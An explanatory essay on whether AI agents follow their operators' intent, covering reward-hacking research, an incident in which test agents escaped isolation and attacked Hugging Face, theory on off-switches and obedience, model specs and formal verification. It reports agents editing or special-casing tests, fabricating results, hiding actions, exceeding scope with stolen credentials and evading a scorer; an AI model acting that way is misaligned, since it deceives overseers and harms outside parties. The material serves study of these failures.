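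The faulty measure can also be a network, such as the reward model that developers often train to score a language model's answers. They then train the language model to score well. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The language models learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models, and several models ended up mentioning goblins excessively. Nobody writing a specification would have thought to rule out this flaw.

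### Tests that honest code cannot pass

Researchers can't tell from the database's speed whether the agent knew that its users wanted to store data. To study rule-breaking directly, they need tasks in which success is evidence of a violation. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by altering the tests in existing programming problems so that they contradict the written task. In one problem, the correct answer to an example is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. In another version, the tests require two incompatible results for the same input. The agent is told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are wrong, so it can pass only by breaking its instructions.

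On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of real repairs to large programs, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected result in the tests was wrong and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests. Others obeyed the wording of the ban on editing tests but wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

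Stricter prompts greatly reduced cheating on the short problems. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the contradictory versions. With the strictest, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The loosest prompt included instructions to "pass all tests" and to follow the written task, and the agent could not do both, so some of that cheating was an attempt to follow the first instruction. On the large programs, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

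Letting the agent end a task by asking for human help worked better. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although it had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but somewhat reduced performance on ordinary tasks. These results suggest that many agents cheat because they have no approved way to stop trying, which an operator can fix without retraining the model.

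### Do the models know?

A model that breaks an instruction may not have understood it, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) offers evidence that o3 did understand. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program fetched the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

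On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted. Even a right answer afterwards doesn't show that the model had considered the question beforehand, since people often recognise a mistake only when asked about it. But METR also examined o3's private reasoning on some earlier tasks, and found explicit reasoning about the cheat in the cases that an automated classifier had flagged.

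Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. METR added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. According to the figures MIRI reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs (80%) with the original prompt and 19 (95%) when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended. The increase could easily be chance, but the instruction plainly did not solve the problem. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 cheated in 14 runs.

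METR contrasts language models with the boat-race agent, which had no general knowledge of racing and could not have known it was doing anything wrong. A language model can describe the rule, explain why it exists and still break it. METR attributes the cheating to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, as cheating often does. Punishing the cheating that a monitor catches may therefore teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. METR suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring instead.

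Operators should not expect any of these rates in ordinary use. *ImpossibleBench* removes every honest way to succeed, and METR's results varied greatly between tasks. METR found o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of software tasks and in every run of one AI research task. In the research tasks, the model could read the scoring code, which may have made cheating easier and a more obvious option. METR also thinks it may have missed some cases of cheating.

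To turn such figures into a forecast, the company would have to know how often its invoice agent meets a task it can't complete honestly. If that happens with one invoice in 100 and the agent cheats on 54% of those invoices, it will cheat on about one invoice in 185 overall. If it happens with one in 10,000, the agent will cheat on about one in 18,500. The agent may also cheat on tasks it could have done honestly, which *ImpossibleBench* does not measure.

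In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The incidents come from an assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Some of the agents had fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. This is enough to take the problem seriously, but the count alone doesn't show how often agents act this way, because that depends on how many tasks they carried out.

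### Cheating that spreads

A company with a large backlog might run many invoice agents that read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that reading one another's work can drastically change how agents behave. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems with one faulty test. The agents could report the test or submit correct code that failed it, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

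When agents running one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put the same model in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code and whether it was accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 when it was removed. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated.

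These results make it harder to distinguish misreading an instruction from knowingly violating it. Some agents wrote that the record suggested the approach was "deemed acceptable". An agent that sees its operator accept a forbidden shortcut has some reason to think the operator doesn't mean the rule, much as a new employee would. But approval explains only part of the copying. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The agents that still copied may have done so because the record showed them a method that worked.

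In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. That 34% is hard to interpret because it is almost the same as the 33% of agents that cheated in the earlier experiment before seeing anyone's work. Rejection may have failed to remove an existing tendency to cheat.

The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. The habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already showed an accepted cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

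Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, so neither high capability nor seeing others cheat makes cheating inevitable. But 84 trials are too few to rule out a low rate of cheating. Vaid also notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. It is still unknown how often a first cheat arises and spreads among agents doing other kinds of work.

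### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

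The test measured hacking ability. Each agent had to break into target software through a particular flaw and retrieve data as proof. The test's developers did not know that some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

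Most of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the proof without breaking in, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to evade.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR looked for signs of awareness in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

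Ethical reasoning occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to join. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and a fourth vetoed the idea as social engineering, even though the break-in was already under way. METR searched its transcripts and found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they saw no way to do it.

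The evidence is limited because the researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts, and could not query the unreleased model that was mainly involved. The setting was also unusual because the agents had been told to break into something, unlike an agent that pays invoices. METR had suggested a year earlier that a model might treat tests of hacking as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. But the pressures were fairly ordinary: an impossible task, a score to earn and other agents that had already broken the rules. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that persistence is valuable "but can amplify misalignment".

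The agent that wrote "outside intended scope" had understood the limit correctly, so better comprehension would have made little difference. The attack wound down for other reasons. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

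## Can the machine work out the intent for itself?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the attack went beyond their task. But even a machine that is willing to follow its operator's intent has to find out what that intent is, and the instruction alone often does not make it clear. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) cites an early attempt to solve this problem, the "Do What I Mean" software that Warren Teitelman described in 1970. When a programmer made an error in the language Lisp, the software guessed what they had meant to write and corrected it automatically.

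If a clerk types "pay Smtih Ltd", a program of this kind can safely assume Smith Ltd. But if the company also has a supplier called Smit Ltd, the program could pay the wrong firm. To guess well, it would need to know something about what the clerk was trying to achieve.

### Instructions as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

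The robot can do better if it knows which terrain Alice had in mind. It assumes that she picked a reward that would lead to good behaviour there, though she may have made mistakes:

*P*(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*).

*V* is the average true value of what the robot would do if it followed the stated reward in the situations Alice considered. The number *β* measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. On a map without lava, a robot behaves the same way whether its reward for lava is negative, zero or positive. Alice's choice of reward is then no evidence of how she values lava, so the robot should remain unsure.

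Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a shortcut across it saves time worth 2, and the robot thinks the lava itself is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The shortcut is worth 2 on average, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. *Inverse Reward Design* instead has the robot plan for the worst of the rewards it still considers plausible. The shortcut then scores −8, so the robot goes round.

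In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed rewards for maps of dirt and grass, then tested the robots on maps that were 5% lava. The robots reliably avoided the lava when they had a separate signal for each kind of terrain. They did worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target.

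The same reasoning would help with the company's rule against paying an invoice number twice. Whoever wrote the rule was thinking of bills that each had one number. For those bills, "never pay for the same goods twice" would have led to the same payments. An agent that treats the rule as evidence would consider both versions possible, and hold a bill that comes back under a new number.

This caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. The method works only if something close to the true reward is among the possibilities the machine considers. The machine also needs information about which situations the author had in mind, which it can get from a training map but not from a one-line email from the finance director.

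### When deferring pays

An unsure machine can also leave the decision to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot whose goal is to serve a person would do this. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either permit it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to that person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

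Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

| Person's error rate *e* | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act |

If the robot estimates a probability *p* that the action is good, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*). The robot therefore defers only when *e* is below 1 − *p*, meaning that it estimates the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure will ignore a person who errs 2% of the time, because acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.7. That is the right choice if the 99% is accurate, but a robot that is wrongly 99% sure will also ignore the person, just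 when the person most needs the switch to work.

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a human. In an example from *The Off-Switch Game*, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. Adults also make mistakes, and the paper's model assumes they do so mainly when little is at stake. That is more optimistic about human judgment than assuming a fixed error rate, since a tired manager can easily misjudge a large invoice.

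Designers might try to keep a robot deferential by making it extremely unsure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their result also depends on the robot learning what the person wants only from the person's decision. If the robot can learn this another way, it may do better by disabling the switch, finding out, and then deciding for itself.

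### The price of obedience

The off-switch game has one decision, but an operator usually gives many orders, and a machine can learn from all of them. Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys with one that uses past orders to estimate what the person wants and does whatever is best by that estimate. If people sometimes give orders that do not serve their own preferences, the second robot can do better, provided its assumptions about people are right.

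A robot can do better than its orders only by disobeying them, since obeying an order achieves exactly as much as the ordered action does. As the robot learns what the person wants, it obeys less. Eventually it follows an order only when it is the best one the person could have given.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Suppose the invoice agent has no notion of goodwill between firms. If a manager tells it to pay a struggling supplier early, it can explain the order only as a mistake, so it "corrects" the order. Giving the robot extra, irrelevant features was much safer. It then obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

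Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that it lacks a feature. It obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own assessment of them, and checks whether it would have followed each one had that order been the first. A robot with the right features almost always would have, at least with the estimation method they recommend. If the robot often would not have, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this method helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

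"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. The long-term goal is uncomfortable for an operator who wants a machine to do only what they intend, because the better the machine gets at judging what people want, the less their actual instructions constrain it.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

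Choosing the right features would not solve the whole problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a machine could know what a person would do in every situation and still be unable to tell what the person wants.

Let *π* be the person's complete behaviour, *R* a reward function describing what they want, and *p* a "planner", the process that turns their wants into actions, including its biases and mistakes. The machine knows *π* and looks for a *p* and an *R* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The first theorem is that for every *R*, some *p* satisfies this equation. The proof is short, because a planner that produces *π* whatever the person wants satisfies it for every *R*.

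Suppose a finance director keeps paying bills late and running up fees. Each of these explanations predicts everything the director does, on this matter and every other:

| What the director wants | How the director plans |
|---|---|
| To save money | Sensibly, but forgetfully |
| Exactly what the director does, late fees included | Perfectly |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habit |
| To lose money | By doing whatever a forgetful person who wanted to save money would do |

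Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it, and show that preferring the simplest does not help. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. "Fixed habit" adds almost nothing to that description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to record which of the director's actions are mistakes and how strong each bias is.

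Reversing the sign of both the wants and the planner adds only a few lines, so "wants to lose money" is nearly as simple as "wants to save money". A machine that settled on the wrong one would try to ruin the company.

The argument has some weaknesses. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. They also present the claim that realistic explanations are more complex as a conjecture, supported by examples and informal argument.

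Armstrong and Mindermann also give the best reply to their own theorem, which is that people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity, such as that a man who swears after pressing a button probably regrets pressing it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will let a machine infer the rest. Language models have presumably learned many of these assumptions from human writing, which would help explain why they usually understand what a user is asking for.

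But neither the machine nor its designers can confirm the assumptions just by observing people. Asking people does not solve this, because an answer is also behaviour, and the machine has to assume that it is sincere and well considered. The assumptions are not universal either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which the order of survey questions changed what people said about their values. An operator can reasonably hope that a machine will infer intent with a low error rate, but behaviour cannot prove that it will.

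### When to ask

*Inverse Reward Design* ends by suggesting that the robot ask its designer follow-up questions. With the numbers from the off-switch game, consulting a manager who errs 10% of the time would raise the value of the decision from 2 to 5, so the agent should ask if the interruption takes away less than 3. If the agent asks about a thousand invoices a day, the manager may start approving them without reading them. Once the manager's error rate reaches 40%, asking gains nothing, even if the interruption does no harm.

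Asking a human can help a great deal. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated far less when it could do so. But its tests contradicted one another, which gave it a clear reason to stop. A bill resent under a new number gives no such sign, so an agent that doesn't notice the duplicate won't know to ask about it.

The answer to a clarifying question is usually another instruction in ordinary language, with gaps of its own. If an agent asks whether to pay a disputed bill and the manager replies "yes, if they've sorted it out", the agent has to judge what counts as sorted out or ask again. Eventually it has to act on its own interpretation.

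### Written principles

Developers also try to guide these judgements in advance by writing down general principles. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a major revision of the Model Spec, a document of this kind that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

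OpenAI's revised Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A new part covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people want, much as inverse reward design uses the situations a designer had in mind.

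Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against interpreting instructions too literally or too freely. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone "really" wants" replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is a user who wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but should not act as if the user had already changed their mind. Like Milli and colleagues, OpenAI errs on the side of obedience. The model should also ask users when they might not endorse a request on reflection, or when it needs clarification.

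Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that users can now override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects, which only OpenAI could do under the previous version. That principle is especially important to an operator who wants a machine to do only what they intend.

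Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the rules of action in the Model Spec. Good character might guide a model in situations that no rule covers, but rules make it easier for an outsider to tell whether the model has done what its developer said it would.

Even rules can be hard to apply. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one reasonable value against another. In one, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. They gave the requests to 12 models from four companies and scored how strongly each response favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on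 over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

Models from different companies might disagree only because their developers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time, with three AI models as judges. Where the five disagreed most, the judges' majority verdict was that all five had broken the spec in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. When five very different responses all seem to break the rules, the rules may not allow any good response, and Zhang and colleagues found principles that contradicted each other in such cases. They also found requests for which very different responses all passed, so the spec gave little help in choosing between them.

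The judges had the whole document, yet each pair agreed only about 70% of the time. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement came from judges interpreting the same principles differently.

Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to cause conflict, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. The tests also predate the October 2026 revision, which may have fixed some of the problems. But a set of principles is still a specification that somebody has to interpret, and training a model to follow it is a separate problem. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

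### Intent that is missing or moving

All of these methods assume an intent to find. Some writers on alignment doubt that people have much intent beyond the short term. A person has conflicting wishes, and a company has more. Someone who tells a machine to "make this faster" has usually not decided how much faster, or what they would give up for the speed. To fill the gaps, the machine has to predict what its operator would endorse after careful thought, and that prediction relies on a theory of the operator's values. On this view, a machine that merely follows intent either ends up acting on values or goes wrong whenever it meets a hard trade-off.

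Defenders of the idea accept much of this but make a narrower claim. Someone who says "pay this by Friday" intends something definite, and a machine can follow the instruction as the speaker meant it without working out the speaker's broader goals. When the speaker has no definite intent, the machine can ask for clarification or do nothing.

The defenders seem right about short tasks, but their answer gets weaker as tasks get longer. If the company tells an agent to run its finances for five years, nobody at the company will have thought about most of the decisions. An agent that asked about all of them would hardly be running the finances. The company's board could instead settle such questions by vote. Großmann discusses a similar proposal for society at large, to align AI with principles from a fair process, and objects that people then have to agree on what makes a process fair. That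 is less of an obstacle for a company, which already has voting rules.

The machine may also change what its operator wants. Großmann calls this "performative target shift", in which an AI system's actions can alter the preferences and values by which people later judge it. Suppose the invoice agent writes the manager's weekly summary and always leads with the discounts it has earned. After a year, the manager may care more about discounts than about keeping suppliers happy. The agent then perfectly serves an intent that it helped create, perhaps without anyone planning it.

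Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining one kind of manipulation as pushing people into situations where they choose badly by their own standards. An agent that sends its doubtful invoices for approval at 5:55 on a Friday, when the manager approves everything, would meet this definition. But applying it requires knowing which of the manager's approvals are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that no one can tell which from behaviour alone. The definition also does not cover the manager who has come to love discounts, because those choices are good by the manager's new standards.

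The company could write down what it wants before it switches the agent on, and let only people who do not rely on the agent's summaries revise that statement. This would guard against gradual drift, but it would also delay changes the company ought to make, for example when the agent correctly reports that the company has been paying too much.

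## What does a proof that a program is correct prove?

Once the company has written down part of what it wants, it can check whether a program does it. Testers run the program on some inputs and look at the results, while formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input. Covering every input matters because software can work well for years and then fail on one odd case. Lawrence Paulson, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, a fault that no test drive would reveal.

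### A small proof

Suppose a simple payment program keeps a record, *paid*, of the invoice numbers it has paid. It works through a queue of approved invoices as follows:

```
for each invoice number n in the queue:
    if n is not in paid:
        send a payment order for n
        add n to paid
```

To prove something about this program, we first state its *precondition*, which is what must be true before it starts. Here, every number in *paid* must have had exactly one payment order, and every other number none. The *postcondition* is what should be true when the program finishes. Here, every number in the queue should have had exactly one order, and no number more than one.

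An *invariant* connects the two. It is a statement that is true when the loop begins and after each pass through it. In this program, the precondition can also serve as the invariant.

The invariant is true at the start by assumption. Suppose it is true just before the program handles some number *n*. If *n* is already in *paid*, the program does nothing, so the invariant stays true. If *n* is not in *paid*, then by the invariant it has had no orders. The program sends one and adds *n* to *paid*, so *n* has now had exactly one order. Nothing has changed for any other number, so the invariant is still true.

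The queue is finite, so the program eventually reaches its end. By then every number in the queue is in *paid*, because the program adds missing numbers and never removes any. The invariant implies that each has had exactly one order, which completes the proof.

The argument holds for any queue of invoices, including an empty one, one with a million invoices, and one that lists the same invoice fifty times.

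Proofs about real programs can run to millions of lines, too many to check by hand, so people write them in a formal language, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A *proof checker* is a program that checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are widely used systems for writing and checking such proofs. Other tools, such as Dafny, find much of the proof automatically, but programmers often have to supply the invariants.

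It does not matter who or what wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents. It assumes that the agent writes code unreliably. When the verification tool cannot prove something, it sends the agent an error message, often with an input that would break the program.

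A checker can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) points out that Lean's acceptance of a proof does not show that an agent preserved the statement its user intended. An agent could also add an axiom, a statement Lean accepts without proof. If the axiom were "no invoice ever gets two payments", the agent could prove that claim simply by citing the axiom. The framework therefore also checks which axioms each proof depends on.

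### What the proof leaves to trust

The theorem about the payment program is conditional, and the company could still pay twice if one of the conditions is false.

| What the proof assumes | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| *paid* is accurate at the start | The power failed last time, after the program sent an order but before it recorded the number |
| Nothing else sends payments | Two copies of the program run at once, and both find the same number missing from *paid* |
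| The "send" command sends one order | The bank's software sends the order again after a delay |
| The computer runs the program as written | The compiler mistranslates it, or a memory fault deletes a number from *paid* |

Swapping the last two lines of the program would stop a power failure from causing a double payment. But the program might then record an invoice as paid and never pay it. The company could instead have the bank reject any second order with the same invoice number, though it would then have to trust the bank's software.

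The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists the trusted base for proofs about encryption code written in Rust. This base includes the Rust compiler, the formal version of each encryption standard, and the assumption that other programs call the code correctly. It doesn't include the proofs or their intermediate claims, because Lean checks those.

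The theorems in that work also do not cover timing. A program can compute the right answer and still leak a secret key through how long it takes to run, so engineers test the compiled code separately for such leaks.

### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel that controls which parts of a computer's memory each program can use. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and that its 200,000-line proof took 20 person-years, or about one working day per person for every two lines of C.

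The seL4 theorem is that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows, whatever requests other programs make. This rules out whole classes of common faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The original proof assumed that the C compiler, about 600 lines of code written in the processor's instructions, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware all worked correctly. The seL4 team later proved, for some processors, that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted there.

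The developers of seL4 still test it. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification, told Paulson that they test code the proof assumes is correct and configurations it does not cover. They also test verified code, to measure its speed and to check that its interface is what they intended.

CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is a verified compiler for C. Roughly, its theorem is that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, the compiled program behaves in a way that the original allows. The theorem does not cover programs whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined, such as those that read past the end of an array. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. In 2009, Leroy estimated that the work had taken about three person-years.

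CompCert's trusted base includes its formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions. It also includes the proof checker, the software that turns the verified code into a runnable compiler, and the tools that turn CompCert's output into an executable program. Early versions also had an unverified front end, the part that reads a C program and prepares it for translation.

### Where verified systems failed

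Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested CompCert and other compilers for their 2011 paper *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built a tool that writes random C programs, compiled each program with several compilers, and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

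CompCert's mistranslations came from its unverified front end. Yang and colleagues also found that its formal model of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that the processor could not represent, though the next tool caught the error. The researchers found no bugs in the verified middle of CompCert after about six years of processor time, while they found bugs in that part of all the other compilers.

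In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. One of these could make a system lose data if it crashed while saving its state.

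Three more bugs were in the specifications. One specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, so a programmer could have broken that feature without the proof failing. The remaining two bugs were in verification tools, which could pass a program without verifying it. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

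The 2017 attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, did not require a programming mistake. When a phone joins a network, the two exchange messages to agree on a secret key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that an eavesdropper could not learn this key. After the exchange, the phone encrypts each packet with the key and a counter, which is safe only if it never uses the same counter value twice with the same key.

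Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described the attack in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. If the phone's last message is lost, the network resends its previous message, and the phone installs the same key again and resets the counter. An attacker can block the phone's message to cause this, and can then decrypt some of the traffic. The attacker still never learns the key, so the theorem held. But the formal model did not cover when the phone should install the key, and the standard allowed it to do so more than once. Similarly, the invoice agent paid twice because it repeated an action after a confirmation was lost.

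A more recent example is a version of zlib, a data compression library, verified in Lean. Its main theorem, given on the blog kirancodes.me, states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte returns the original. The blog reports a test in which an AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual inputs. The agent found no memory flaws in the verified code, but found one in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that every compiled Lean program relies on. It also found a way to make the program stop working. Both bugs were "outside the boundary of what the proofs cover", according to a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026).

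Paulson concludes from such cases that people do not find bugs in verified code. This is partly true by definition. If a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, the program cannot violate the theorem, so any violation must come from a false assumption or a faulty checker. The CompCert result is stronger evidence that verification is useful, because it comes from running the same tests on a verified compiler and unverified ones. The other cases mainly show engineers that they should look for bugs at the boundary between what they have proved and everything else. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test those boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

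### Can anyone prove something about a physical machine?

On 5 October 1960, radar at an American early-warning station in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and the station reported that a large number of Soviet missiles were on their way. The officers assessing the threat were sceptical, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof of the warning program's correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. The designers had not thought of radar signals bouncing off the moon, so their formal model of the sky would have left these reflections out. The specification and the program would both have relied on that model, and the proof would have shown only that the program met the specification.

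Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to say that such proofs show "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". His example is a program that finds two numbers whose product is a given number. Given 14, a program proved correct might answer 1 and 14. If its author then changes the specification to rule out 1, the next version might answer −1 and −14.

A better specification would fix that program, but Smith's deeper objection is that nobody has a theory of how formal models relate to the world. Mathematicians can prove that a program fits a formal model, but they have no comparable way to prove that the model includes everything that matters. Simulations don't help, because they use the same kind of model. The only test is to use the system in the real world. Smith was writing about missile defence, and he hoped that test would never happen.

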